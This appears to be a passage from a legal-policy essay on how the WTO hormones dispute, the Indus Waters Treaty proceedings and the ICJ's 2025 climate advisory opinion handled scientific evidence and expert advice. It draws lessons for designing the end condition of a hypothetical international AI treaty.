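The EU commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific committee on veterinary measures issued opinions in 1999, 2000 and 2002. The committee concluded that oestradiol could start tumours and help them grow, and said it could not identify a safe level for any of the six hormones. In September 2003 the EU adopted a new directive that banned oestradiol permanently and the other five hormones provisionally. The EU told the WTO that it now complied.

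The United States and Canada kept their sanctions. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008) argued to the Appellate Body that the EU had merely repackaged a ban on the same six hormones.

The EU's main argument was legal rather than scientific. It said that it had removed the offending measure by repealing the old directive, and that the WTO should presume it had adopted the replacement in good faith. If the United States and Canada thought the new directive was also unlawful, the EU argued, they should bring a case against it.

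The Appellate Body disagreed. It held that a state removes a measure only when it actually complies, because otherwise the state could end sanctions by passing the same ban under a new number. The presumption of good faith "attaches to the actor, but not to the action itself". The EU might sincerely believe that its directive was lawful and still be wrong. Sanctions could therefore continue until a tribunal confirmed that the EU had complied. The permission to impose them would then lapse automatically.

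Susan Schwab, then US Trade Representative, welcomed the ruling because it meant that a state must "do more than simply claim compliance", as quoted in Drovers' *WTO vindicates sanctions in the EU-hormone dispute*. But under this rule, a state that has corrected its breach remains under sanctions while the case continues, and five years passed between the EU's announcement and the Appellate Body's report.

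The Appellate Body also reversed the panel's finding that the United States and Canada had broken WTO rules by deciding for themselves that the new directive was inadequate. It treated the two governments' criticism at WTO meetings as a first reaction, and held that their original permission to retaliate was still valid. Neither side could decide on its own whether the directive met the condition for lifting sanctions.

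That left the problem of who should bring the question to a tribunal. The WTO has a special procedure for compliance disputes, which has a 90-day target and uses the original panel members where possible. Nobody had used it for the new directive. The EU thought only the complaining states could start it, and the Appellate Body suspected each side feared having to prove the whole case if it went first.

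The Appellate Body ruled that either side could start the procedure and that both had a duty to help obtain a ruling. It also ruled that the burden of proof did not depend on who filed the case. The EU had to describe its new measure clearly and explain how it corrected the faults found in 1998, and the other side had to prove any further objection.

This is a sensible way to handle an ending condition. The state that claims to have met the condition usually knows most about what it has done, so it should explain first, without having to refute every possible objection in advance. An AI treaty would also need to give other states the right to file, because an exclusive consortium would have little reason to ask a court whether its own monopoly should end.

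### Six scientists

Under the SPS Agreement, panels should seek expert advice when a dispute involves scientific issues, so court-appointed experts are much more common at the WTO than at the ICJ. Finding suitable experts for this dispute was still difficult. International organisations and the parties suggested 71 people. Forty were available, and 35 supplied a CV and information about possible conflicts of interest. Every candidate but one drew an objection from at least one party. Only six of the available candidates had extensive expertise in risk analysis, and all six drew objections.

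The panel chose six scientists and consulted them individually, because it wanted to hear minority views as well as any consensus. They answered written questions and then attended a meeting where the parties could also question them.

The EU objected most strongly to Jacques Boisseau, a former director of the French agency for veterinary medicines, and Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London. Both had served on JECFA, a joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies that assesses the safety of food additives and drug residues. In 1999 JECFA had found that residues of the three natural hormones posed no health concern when farmers used the hormones properly. Boisseau chaired that session, and Boobis helped write its report as one of two rapporteurs. The EU argued that JECFA had relied on old data and on methods unsuited to these hormones.

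The panel's defence of its choice was reasonable. The panel needed experts who understood JECFA's work, since both sides kept referring to it. Scientists routinely review research that contradicts their own, and JECFA reached its conclusions by consensus, so its reports were not the work of any one member. Canada added that excluding the two men might have left too few experts to cover every field the panel needed.

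The Appellate Body accepted that both men were highly qualified and said it expected experts to hold strong views. It also dismissed the EU's complaint that Boisseau had told the French Senate in 1996 that the natural hormones were not dangerous, because he had been talking about medical treatment. It dismissed the complaint that Boobis had received money from drug companies, because the EU had not shown that those companies had links to makers of veterinary drugs or of these hormones.

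Their work for JECFA was different, because the panel had asked them to judge a risk assessment that criticized their own. The Appellate Body thought anyone in that position would tend to defend the earlier work. The record supports this concern. Boisseau repeatedly measured the EU's findings against JECFA's. When the United States asked whether there was enough evidence to assess the five provisionally banned hormones, Boobis replied that JECFA had thought so when he took part in its assessment.

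Boisseau and Boobis also answered more of the panel's 62 written questions (59 and 45) than the other four scientists, who answered between 4 and 31 each. The Appellate Body found "justifiable doubts" about the two men's independence and held that the panel had denied the EU a fair hearing. It said the difficulty of finding experts could not excuse this.

The Appellate Body was right about the conflict of interest, but its ruling does not solve the shortage of experts that led the panel to choose Boisseau and Boobis. A panel could question people like them as witnesses about the assessment they helped write, and have others evaluate the rival assessment. The Appellate Body doubted that the panel could have limited their advice this way, given how broad the panel's questions were. Narrower questions would have helped, but the panel would still have needed other experts to answer the rest.

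In an AI case, the ruling would not disqualify a researcher merely for having argued publicly that the ending condition was too strict or too lax. Someone who had helped write the disputed safety assessment would be much harder to appoint.

### Whose science was right?

The panel made another mistake that mattered at least as much. It said it was in no position to evaluate the scientific data itself, so it asked the six experts to do so. It sometimes followed the majority of them, and when they were too divided for that, it adopted the opinions it found most specific and best supported.

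According to the WTO report, this was the wrong standard of review. A panel should not decide whether a government's risk assessment is correct. It should ask four narrower questions:

1. What scientific basis did the government rely on?
2. Does it come from a respected and qualified source, even if most scientists disagree with it?
3. Is the government's reasoning objective and coherent, with enough support in that evidence for its conclusions?
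4. Do the results of the assessment sufficiently justify the measure?

Experts can help with all four questions, but the panel should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion as the government.

The choice of standard mattered most in the argument about how oestradiol causes cancer. If it damages DNA directly, even a very small dose might carry some risk, and the EU could defend a complete ban. If it causes cancer only through its hormonal effect, residues below some level may be harmless. Boobis told the panel there was no good evidence of direct DNA damage in living animals. Another expert, Guttenplan, pointed to a study of mouse skin and said the evidence had become much stronger. A third, Cogliano, thought the science had not proved either side right about a safe level. The two sides were interpreting the same data with different assumptions.

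The panel concluded that the evidence did not support the EU. Under the Appellate Body's test, a government may rely on a respectable minority view, so testimony like Cogliano's could have helped the EU a great deal. The Appellate Body criticised the panel for summarising such testimony without explaining why it did not change the panel's conclusion.

Even agreement among experts might not have been decisive. Boobis, Boisseau and Guttenplan all told the panel that meat from treated cattle posed no appreciable risk of cancer. The Appellate Body said that the panel and its experts had to review the EU's assessment, not decide for themselves whether there was such a risk.

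This restraint is sensible, partly because the SPS Agreement lets each government choose how cautious to be, and a panel that picked the best science would in effect make that choice for it. Scientific majorities are also sometimes wrong, and three trade specialists are unlikely to know when. Simply counting experts would mislead too, as Guttenplan's evidence illustrates. He thought the EU had thoroughly identified possible harms, but that the evidence of those harms actually occurring was weak.

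The argument against this test is that a government with enough money can probably find respectable scientific support for many bans it wants to keep. Judges also still face some scientific questions under the test, because a panel that cannot evaluate the data must decide whether the data support the government's conclusions. It can consult experts, but they may disagree on that too.

On balance, the Appellate Body's test suits a treaty that lets each government choose its own level of protection. It would be harder to apply where a treaty sets one condition for everyone. The ICJ borrowed some of the test's language in the whaling case but applied it to a programme's design and stated aims. *Scientific Fact-finding at the International Court of Justice* (2016) looks to WTO case law for practices that the ICJ could adopt.

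The outcome of an AI ending condition could depend on whose assessment the judges deferred to in this way. Suppose that researchers are divided over whether a safety method works reliably. If judges defer to the consortium's finding that it does not, the monopoly can continue as long as a respectable minority has doubts, but if they defer to a state's finding that it does, the monopoly can end once a respectable minority is satisfied. Both findings could be coherent and well supported. The treaty would have to specify whose finding judges should defer to, or tell them to decide the question afresh.

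### When is old evidence no longer enough?

For the provisional ban on the other five hormones, the question was whether there was enough evidence for a risk assessment. The panel presumed that there was, because JECFA had assessed all five and four had international standards based on its work. To show otherwise, it said, the EU needed a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the fundamental precepts of earlier knowledge.

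One of the EU's main arguments concerned children. A newer and more sensitive test suggested that children produce much less oestradiol before puberty than scientists had believed. If so, a given residue in a steak would raise a child's natural level by a larger proportion than previously thought. Boobis questioned whether scientists had properly validated the test, but he accepted that levels in boys were probably lower than earlier estimates. Another expert, Sippell, thought the available data were insufficient.

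The Appellate Body held that the panel's standard for new research was too strict. New research only had to raise doubt about whether the existing evidence still allowed a sufficiently objective assessment, not overturn the old science. The Appellate Body also thought the panel should have examined more closely whether findings about oestradiol mattered for the other five hormones.

For any condition that depends on a test, a better test can show that an earlier result is unreliable without showing that it was wrong. Requiring only that the result be shown unreliable makes it easier to reopen a settled question, which would favour whoever wanted to keep a restriction in place.

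### No answer

After reversing the panel's findings on all six hormones, the Appellate Body considered deciding for itself whether the EU had complied. It had decided such questions in earlier cases when the panel had found enough facts or the parties agreed on them. Here the parties disputed the facts, and the panel had applied the wrong test and relied on two experts it should not have used, so the Appellate Body made no finding on whether the EU had complied.

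The Appellate Body also could not send the case back to the panel, because WTO rules do not give it that power. Instead, it recommended that the parties start compliance proceedings "without delay". The 1998 rulings and the permission to impose sanctions remained in force.

A new panel with independent experts and the correct test might have been able to answer the question. The Appellate Body could not, because it heard only appeals on law and had no sound findings of fact to work with. An AI treaty that allowed appeals could avoid this problem by letting the appeal court appoint experts or return a case to the judges who heard the evidence.

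By default, sanctions lasted until a tribunal confirmed compliance, so the lack of an answer favoured the United States and Canada. Drafters of an AI ending condition should assume that a court will sometimes be unable to rule, and choose the default for that case.

### A settlement, and an appeal court without judges

No compliance panel decided whether the 2003 directive had corrected the breach. In May 2009 the EU agreed to admit a duty-free quota of high-quality beef from untreated cattle, at first 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000. In return, the United States agreed to scale back its sanctions and then suspend them. Canada reached a similar agreement with the EU in 2011. The EU kept its ban. The US Trade Representative's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* now lists the case as concluded.

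The governments could settle without agreeing about the science because the dispute was largely about lost sales, which access for other beef could offset. A disagreement over whether it is safe to end an AI monopoly would be harder to settle this way. States might trade access to the consortium's models or a share of its profits, but neither would make independent development safer.

The Appellate Body has been unable to take new appeals since December 2019. It needs three members to hear an appeal, and the United States has blocked appointments for years, under presidents of both parties. The last member left in November 2020, and in 2026 the body still has none. A state that loses before a panel can appeal anyway, which prevents the panel's report from becoming binding. The EU, Canada and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United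 States has not joined them. If the United States and the EU fought the hormones case again today, the loser could leave it unresolved by filing an appeal.

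## The Indus Waters Treaty: an engineer for technical questions, a tribunal for legal ones

The WTO's appeal judges left the hormones dispute open partly because they could rule only on law and had no sound findings of fact. Under the Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960, an engineer decides technical disagreements and a tribunal that includes engineers decides legal ones. This arrangement worked fairly well for one dam. In a later case, the two governments could not agree whether their disagreement was technical or legal, and since 2022 both an engineer and a tribunal have been examining the same two power plants.

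### Questions, differences and disputes

The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. The western rivers pass through Indian-controlled territory before reaching Pakistan. India must let them flow, but under Article III and Annexure D it may build run-of-river hydroelectric plants, which store relatively little water. Annexure D restricts their design because a dam with large openings low in its wall would let India empty the reservoir and then hold back a large volume of water while refilling it.

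Article IX sorts disagreements into three kinds. According to the World Bank, which brokered the treaty, "questions" go to the Permanent Indus Commission, where each country has one commissioner. "Differences" go to a neutral expert, and "disputes" go to a court of arbitration.

The neutral expert must be a highly qualified engineer. Part 1 of Annexure F lists the matters the expert can decide, including whether a plant's design meets the criteria in Annexure D. Either commissioner can ask for an expert, and the World Bank appoints one after consulting both governments. Annexure G governs the court of arbitration, which has seven members when both states take part and must include an engineer. The decisions of both bodies are final and binding.

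If the commissioners cannot agree whether a difference is on the list, the expert decides that too, so an engineer may have to interpret the treaty before examining a dam. Under paragraph 7 of Annexure F, quoted in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Neutral Expert Issues Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to his Competence* (2025), the expert can keep the whole matter, keep part of it or declare all of it a dispute.

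Engineers on the court of arbitration have more power than any of the ICJ's sources of expertise, because they deliberate with the lawyers and vote. The first such court, which sat from 2010, included Howard Wheater, the hydrologist who had addressed the ICJ as Argentina's counsel in Pulp Mills, and Judge Simma, who had dissented in that case. The parties know who the engineers are but cannot hear what they tell the other members in private. Having engineers on the court also does not make party-appointed experts unnecessary. Pakistan brought five to that arbitration, according to an award published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which provides administrative support to such tribunals.

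### Baglihar: an engineer decides

In January 2005 Pakistan asked for a neutral expert to examine Baglihar, a 450-megawatt plant that India was building on the Chenab. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer. The Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* lists Pakistan's objections, which concerned several parts of the dam:

- The spillway lets floodwater past the dam, and gates let the operator control the flow.
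- Pondage is the working store of water that allows a plant to generate more power at busy times. It lies above the dead storage, which the plant does not normally draw on.
- Freeboard is the height of the wall above the full reservoir.
- The intake carries water to the turbines.

Lafitte delivered a 116-page decision in February 2007. Kashmir Life's *Baglihar* counted six determinations, three in favour of each side.

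| Issue | India's design | Pakistan's objection | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest flood to plan for | India's estimate | Too high | Accepted India's estimate |
| Spillway gates | Gated spillway | The site did not need gates | Accepted the gates |
| Height of the openings | Five low outlets | Not at the highest level | Accepted the outlets |
| Pondage | 37.5 million cubic metres | Should be 6.22 million | 32.56 million |
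| Top of the dam | 844.5 metres above sea level | Too much freeboard | 843 metres |
| Turbine intake | 818 metres above sea level | Too low | 821 metres |

Lafitte relied heavily on modern engineering practice. According to Business Recorder's *Baglihar Dam and Hydroelectric Project*, he accepted the gates because 89 per cent of such spillways worldwide have them. He accepted the five outlets because they served to control both sediment and floods, in line with international practice. But the test under the treaty is whether conditions at the site make a gated spillway "necessary", and the design of other dams is useful but not decisive evidence of that.

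The even score also overstates Pakistan's success. Lafitte cut the pondage by only 13 per cent, to more than five times the figure Pakistan had proposed, and pondage was not the main source of India's control over the river. In *Outlets, Spillways and Power Intakes*, a presentation as Pakistan's counsel in the later arbitration, Webb (2024) said India could control about 209 million cubic metres through Baglihar's lowest outlet. That is more than six times the pondage Lafitte allowed.

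Both governments nevertheless welcomed the decision. Pakistan's power minister called it a "victory" but reserved the right to challenge the finding on the spillway gates (Varma 2007, *Pak terms Baglihar verdict as 'victory'*). India's water minister was pleased that Lafitte had upheld the overall design. According to Water Power Magazine, India had offered before his appointment to reduce the freeboard, and it expected no difficulty making the other changes. A US diplomatic cable published by Dawn quotes India as saying that the changes "all arise from calculations" and not from the treaty's basic principles.

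India had good reason to describe the result this way. It could accept the engineer's corrections to its numbers because the engineer had approved its general approach to building dams. Pakistan's remaining objection was to that approach.

The same issue came before the first court of arbitration, which Pakistan had requested over India's Kishenganga plant. The court gave its final award in December 2013, according to India's Ministry of Water Resources. The court prohibited drawdown flushing (lowering a reservoir below its dead storage level to wash out sediment). Pakistan's commissioner said this ruling bound India at all future plants, and refused to accept the treaty interpretation of Lafitte, the engineer whose decision had favoured India.

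### Two forums for the same two plants

The next disagreement was over the design of two plants, the 330-megawatt Kishenganga plant and the 850-megawatt Ratle project on the Chenab. Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in 2015, according to Greater Kashmir, but in August 2016 requested a court of arbitration instead. Less than two months later, India asked for a neutral expert to decide questions essentially identical to some of Pakistan's.

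The World Bank could make appointments, but it had no power to choose between the two forums. It paused both processes in December 2016 and did not lift the pause until 2022. *Indus Waters Treaty, 1960* (2022), a study from a Pakistani policy institute, says the delay caused "irreparable damage" to Pakistan. That is a partisan assessment, but the pause did favour India, which opened Kishenganga in 2018 while no one could rule on its design.

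In October 2022 the World Bank let both cases proceed. It appointed Michel Lino, the president of the International Commission on Large Dams, as neutral expert, and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as chair of the court of arbitration. Each body could decide its own jurisdiction, as The Express Tribune explains.

India refused to take part in the arbitration, so the court has five members instead of seven. One of them is Al-Khasawneh, who wrote the joint dissent in Pulp Mills with Simma. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) sets out India's legal argument that either commissioner, acting alone, can take a difference to a neutral expert, but that the difference becomes a dispute only if both commissioners agree or the expert says so. *The Indus waters treaty* (2026), a version of the argument published by India's embassy in Bhutan, adds that Annexure G provides for a court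 only "if the necessity arises".

This reading would prevent parallel cases, but it would also let one commissioner keep a matter out of court until an engineer agreed that it belonged there. The arbitrators unanimously rejected India's objections in July 2023. They later held that a court of arbitration can rule on a matter that no neutral expert has considered.

Pakistan made the opposite objection to Lino. It argued that India's points were disputes, or that he should at least wait for the arbitrators to rule. In January 2025 Lino found that the points concerned whether the designs met the criteria in Annexure D, which put them on the expert's list. He thought they raised some questions of treaty interpretation, but only "incidental" ones. He also saw no reason to wait for the arbitrators.

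Each state had therefore failed to stop the proceedings it opposed. Both rulings on competence are plausible when read separately, because a question such as whether a dam needs low outlets is both technical and legal. The treaty had no rule for which body should go first when both could reasonably claim competence over such a question.

### What makes an outlet "necessary"?

In August 2025 the arbitrators ruled on how to interpret the design limits but did not decide whether either plant met them. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025), India must let the western rivers flow, with a narrow exception for hydroelectric plants. Where the treaty's limits conflict with engineering best practice, India must follow the limits.

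Under this approach, India should start with a design that has no low outlets. It may add one for sediment only if no other method would be effective, and must then choose the smallest outlet at the highest reasonable level. Only conditions at the site, such as the width of the valley, can justify a gated spillway, not the higher cost of an alternative. If Pakistan objects, India has to prove that its design complies.

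Lafitte had started from good engineering practice, while the arbitrators started from the treaty's prohibitions. The arbitrators' approach is more faithful to the text, since the drafters would have had little reason to write such detailed limits if they had wanted India to follow ordinary practice. The arbitrators also found the limits on outlets, spillways and intakes far more important to Pakistan's security than those on pondage and freeboard, where Pakistan had won two of its three successes at Baglihar.

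The arbitrators still needed engineering to interpret the law. The treaty limits pondage to twice the amount "required for Firm Power", meaning the power a plant can produce at a historically low river flow. Pakistan wanted to calculate this from the river's flow alone. India also wanted to count the plant's capacity and its expected pattern of generation, which would usually allow more storage. The arbitrators looked at how dam engineers understood these terms when the treaty was written. They accepted by four votes to one that capacity and generating pattern mattered, with Al-Khasawneh dissenting in part.

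India could justify a larger reservoir by predicting that a plant would run for fewer hours a day. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a river carries 100 cubic metres of water per second. A plant that stores the whole flow for 12 hours a day and generates during the other 12 needs to hold 4.32 million cubic metres, and its limit is twice that, or 8.64 million. If it plans to generate for only six hours, it must store the flow for the other 18, so it needs to hold 6.48 million and the limit rises to 12.96 million.

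To prevent this, the arbitrators required a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) reports that they unanimously made this requirement more specific in May 2026. The projection must match how the plant will actually operate. They will presume that the projection complies if the plant supplies power at times of peak demand and follows actual demand across the week. Otherwise India must justify it with specific data. This resembles the test in the whaling case, where the ICJ asked Japan to explain its sample sizes, but here the arbitrators announced the test before applying it to a particular project.

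The arbitrators also ruled on how the two bodies relate. A court's interpretation binds Lino and later neutral experts, while an expert's decision binds only on the listed questions and only for the plant concerned. This is a sensible division of labour, since one authority should settle what "necessary" means for every dam, and an engineer can then apply that definition to a particular site. But the ruling came nine years after Pakistan requested a court, and India does not recognise the arbitrators' authority to make it.

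An engineer has a clear advantage over judges in assessing the design of a particular dam. Lafitte could set the pondage at a figure that neither government had proposed and move an intake up by three metres. Judges relying on the burden of proof might have rejected India's figure without being able to supply a better one. The arbitrators acknowledged that applying phrases such as "sound and economical design" takes the judgment of very experienced engineers.

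An AI treaty's ending condition would probably mix technical and legal questions in the same way. Suppose a treaty ended a monopoly once researchers had a "reliable" method for controlling advanced AI systems. Specialists could measure how often a method failed, but someone would first have to decide what failure rate counted as "reliable". If the treaty left that open, each side would have a reason to choose the forum it expected to favor it. Drafters could reduce this problem by having a court define the term before specialists apply it, and by having a single body settle disputes over whether a question is legal or technical.

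### The case continues without India

In April 2025 militants killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then declared the water treaty "in abeyance", according to Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026).

India asked Lino to suspend the proceedings it had started. He refused because a suspension would have let one party decide when the case stopped and resumed. India withdrew, and in November 2025 Lino held a five-day meeting in Vienna with only Pakistan present, as described in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026).

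Lino at least had India's written case from 2023, and he had visited both plants in June 2024. The arbitrators had no submissions from India and had toured a different plant, on the Pakistani side, to learn how this kind of dam works. They pieced together India's views from the commission's records, letters and earlier cases, and ordered Pakistan to hand over documents. Engineers among the decision-makers matter more when one side is absent, because no opposing expert is there to point out mistakes. But they still depend on the absent state for current information about what it is building.

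Meanwhile, construction at Ratle continued. Pakistan had asked Lino to seek a promise from India not to pour concrete for part of the spillway until after his next site visit. In April 2025 he replied that he could control only the procedure, not the building work, but warned that his decision might require India to alter finished structures. He told India to send an updated construction schedule, but India never sent one.

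Pakistan next asked for an early ruling on Ratle's outlets, spillway, intakes and freeboard, leaving pondage for later. Lino refused in December 2025, explaining that the parts of a dam affect one another and that he might overlook something if he ruled on some of them before pondage. This was a good engineering reason to wait, but the delay gave India more time to build.

So Pakistan turned to the arbitrators. India did not attend the hearing in April 2026 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026). On 31 August the arbitrators unanimously held that the treaty remained in force and that none of India's possible grounds justified suspending it. They prohibited India from concreting Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision. Arab News reported that this decision was expected in July 2027. India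 must also give notice of changes to the construction schedule (Ziegler, *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*, 2026).

The arbitrators used a power that the engineer lacked to ensure that the engineer's decision would still matter. A treaty on AI would need to provide a similar power if a state could train new systems while specialists were still deciding whether the state was allowed to.

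Pakistan welcomed the ruling and India rejected it, Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) reported in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*. India called the court illegally constituted and said the decision would not affect its projects, according to The New Indian Express' *India rejects Hague court’s Indus Waters ruling, says it has ‘no jurisdiction’* (2026). Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reported that India's terms had not changed by October. On 18 November the two countries argued about the rivers at the UN Security Council.

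Japan left the whaling convention as its terms allowed. The arbitrators found that India had no such option, so its obligations continue. That finding strengthens Pakistan's legal position and would matter if the two governments negotiated again, but there is little sign that it has changed India's conduct.

For now, India is limited more by its lack of reservoirs than by the ruling. Without reservoirs, it can use little more of the western rivers, according to Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026). Vatsa (2026) also writes in *India-Pakistan Water Row* that large-scale storage or diversion is years away. Pakistan therefore has some time to seek a settlement. If a state left an AI treaty with its data centres already running, the other members might have far less time.

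## The climate change advisory opinion (2025): relying on an established scientific panel

In the cases discussed so far, at least one side rejected the other's technical claims. When the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on climate change in 2025, the states taking part agreed on the main science, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had been summarising since 1990. The judges appointed no expert and called no witnesses. They met some IPCC scientists in private and then took most of their facts from the panel's reports.

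### A request with the science built in

On 29 March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences they face if their acts or failures to act have caused significant harm. It was requesting an advisory opinion, which tells a UN body what the law is but does not bind states. An advisory case has no claimant or defendant.

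According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), 132 states co-sponsored the request, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The request's preamble cited a scientific consensus that human emissions are "unequivocally the dominant cause" of warming since the mid-20th century. UN members had therefore endorsed the central scientific finding before the judges considered it.

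The preamble took this finding from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member countries. Every five to seven years, IPCC experts review thousands of scientific papers and report what researchers know and how strongly they agree. They state each finding as a fact or give it a level of confidence, such as "high confidence". Outside experts and governments review the full reports, and government representatives go through each Summary for Policymakers line by line.

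### Nine scientists in a private meeting

The International Court of Justice reported in a press release, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2024), that 98 states and 12 international organisations had asked to take part in hearings due to open on 2 December 2024. On 26 November the judges met nine scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in The Hague, led by its chair, Jim Skea. The Court announced the meeting that day, named all nine scientists and said the aim was to improve the judges' understanding of the IPCC's key findings. The IPCC published the same names, but neither body disclosed the judges' questions or the scientists' answers.

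In *The Return of Not-Quite “Phantom Experts”?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Michael Becker and Cecily Rose compared the meeting to the Court's use of unnamed internal experts, which the Pulp Mills dissenters had condemned. They accepted that some judges might need a crash course in climate science. But the states in the case could not attend, and there was no sign of a transcript, so they could not respond to what the scientists said. Becker and Rose also doubted that the meeting had a clear legal basis. The Court's Rules let it call experts to give evidence but do not seem to provide for private meetings, although the Court can adapt its procedure for advisory opinions.

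Becker and Rose thought the judges could have questioned the scientists in public without letting dozens of states join in. The Court could also have sent participants a transcript before the hearings, or put written questions and answers in the case file. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes hears experts in closed session too, but the parties' representatives usually attend and the court keeps a verbatim record.

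The main reply to this criticism is that the Court announced the meeting and named the scientists, which it does not do with internal experts. Becker and Rose acknowledged this but called it a "veneer of transparency". Nicholas Robinson, an environmental lawyer at Pace University in New York, defended the Court in a comment on their article. He pointed out that the IPCC's reports are public, that governments had discussed them before publication and that no participant had objected to the meeting.

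Robinson is right that this was much less troubling than secret advice. States knew who had briefed the judges, and the published reports gave them a good idea of what the briefing contained. But anyone who explains a report chooses what to emphasise, and nobody outside the room could correct a misleading explanation. Katalin Sulyok suggests in *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that science would probably have played a much smaller part in the opinion without the meeting. If so, the participants had good reason to want a transcript, which the Court could easily have provided.

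### Facts the Court took as given

The Court delivered its opinion unanimously on 23 July 2025. It said it would rely primarily on the IPCC's reports, "which participants agree constitute the best available science". The findings it adopted included these:

- Human activities have unequivocally caused global warming, and the average surface temperature in 2011–2020 was 1.1 °C higher than in 1850–1900.
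- Human influence is very likely the main cause of sea level rise since 1971.
- Between 3.3 and 3.6 billion people are highly vulnerable to climate change.
- Warming will more likely than not reach 1.5 °C before 2040, even with very low emissions.
- The best estimates for the end of the century range from 1.4 °C to 4.4 °C, depending on emissions.

The judges often repeated the IPCC's confidence levels along with its findings, so they did not have to assess the certainty of each finding themselves. They mentioned no standard of proof in their review of the science.

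The Court also borrowed definitions from the IPCC. It gave the panel's definition of "climate system" first, then noted that the one in the 1992 UN climate convention was substantially equivalent. In the whaling case, it had refused to let one scientist's criteria define "scientific research". The two approaches are compatible because the scientific and legal definitions of "climate system" matched, so the judges did not have to choose between them.

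### The 1.5 °C limit and "best available science"

The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The Court held that 1.5 °C had become the parties' primary goal. It called this a "scientifically based consensus target", but it based its legal argument on what states had agreed. At meetings in 2021 and 2023, the parties had resolved to pursue the 1.5 °C limit, and under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, such a later agreement shows what a treaty means. The Court added that its reading was consistent with the treaty's requirement to base emission cuts on the best available science.

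Science alone could not have set the 1.5 °C limit. The IPCC can estimate how much more harm 2 °C of warming would do than 1.5 °C, but it has also concluded that 1.5 °C is not "safe" for most nations. Governments had already made the political choice of how much harm to accept. Members of an AI treaty could likewise agree on a numerical threshold, or revise one later, so judges would not have to choose it.

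The Court gave science more independent weight when it considered how careful states must be. As in Pulp Mills, it treated the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as one of due diligence. For the climate, it called this standard "stringent", because the IPCC's findings established the risk beyond dispute. The standard can become stricter as knowledge improves. Scientific uncertainty does not justify delay, and states must seek out the scientific information they need, although the Court may excuse a state that lacks the means to obtain it or act on it.

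The Court also said that if a state is outside the climate treaties and does not co-operate with their members as a member would, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies meet its general legal duties. In Pulp Mills, by contrast, the Court had refused to make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had given an advisory opinion on climate change in May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. The tribunal considered states' duties under the 1982 law of the sea convention, while the ICJ considered international law as a whole, but the two courts reached similar conclusions about the care states must take. The ICJ cited the tribunal when it called this standard of care stringent, and it adopted the tribunal's way of assessing risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Like the ICJ, the tribunal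 was giving advice, so it did not have to decide whether one state had harmed another.

### What the Court left for later cases

The Court held that emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself. A state may break the law if it fails to take proper care, for example when it licenses or subsidises fossil fuels, but the Court did not say which states had done so.

A state that wants compensation must also prove that another state's breach caused its losses. Some participants argued that such proof was impossible for climate change, and others that the Court should presume causation. The Court rejected both arguments and required a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the injury, the same test it had applied to Congo's war losses.

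Judges would apply this test in two steps. They would first ask whether climate change caused an event or trend, such as a heatwave. The Court thought science could often answer this question. Then they would ask how far a particular state was responsible for the damage, which depends on the facts of each case. The Court noted that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to global emissions.

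That figure would not decide a claim. Suppose an island state sued a large emitter over a flooded harbour. The judges would need to know how much global warming had raised the water, how much of that warming the defendant had caused, and how much of its emissions resulted from a breach of its duties. The IPCC's reports would help with the first question, though the parties would probably need their own experts on the harbour. The last question is partly legal, because it depends on what the defendant should have done instead.

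Sulyok describes how two judges drew different legal conclusions from the IPCC's data. Judge Yusuf focused on historical emissions, most of which came from richer countries, and thought each state's responsibility should reflect its total emissions since 1850. Judge Nolte pointed out that about 42 per cent of all emissions dated from 1990 or later, and thought unlawful acts had caused only a limited part of the total. Sulyok considers the two sets of figures equally sound. The judges disagreed about which figures mattered in law, and more climate research would not settle that.

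*The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* notes that the opinion also leaves unclear how a court could tell whether a state had met its duty of prevention. It suggests using a set of indicators to judge the state's efforts as a whole. A post on a Columbia Law School blog says such gaps have an advantage, because avoiding the most controversial issues let the Court be unanimous.

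Other courts have started to use the opinion. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the European Court of Human Rights cited it in October 2025 in a case about Norwegian oil and gas. The court held that environmental assessments of petroleum projects must use the best available science and include emissions from exported fuel.

### When the ICJ accepts outside findings

The Court had often relied on other bodies' findings before, mostly in cases about war and human rights. Becker (2025), in *Recent developments in reliance upon third-party fact-finding*, starts with three factors from the Court's 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. The Court said it would consider who produced the evidence, how they produced it and what kind of evidence it was, including whether the facts were agreed or uncontested.

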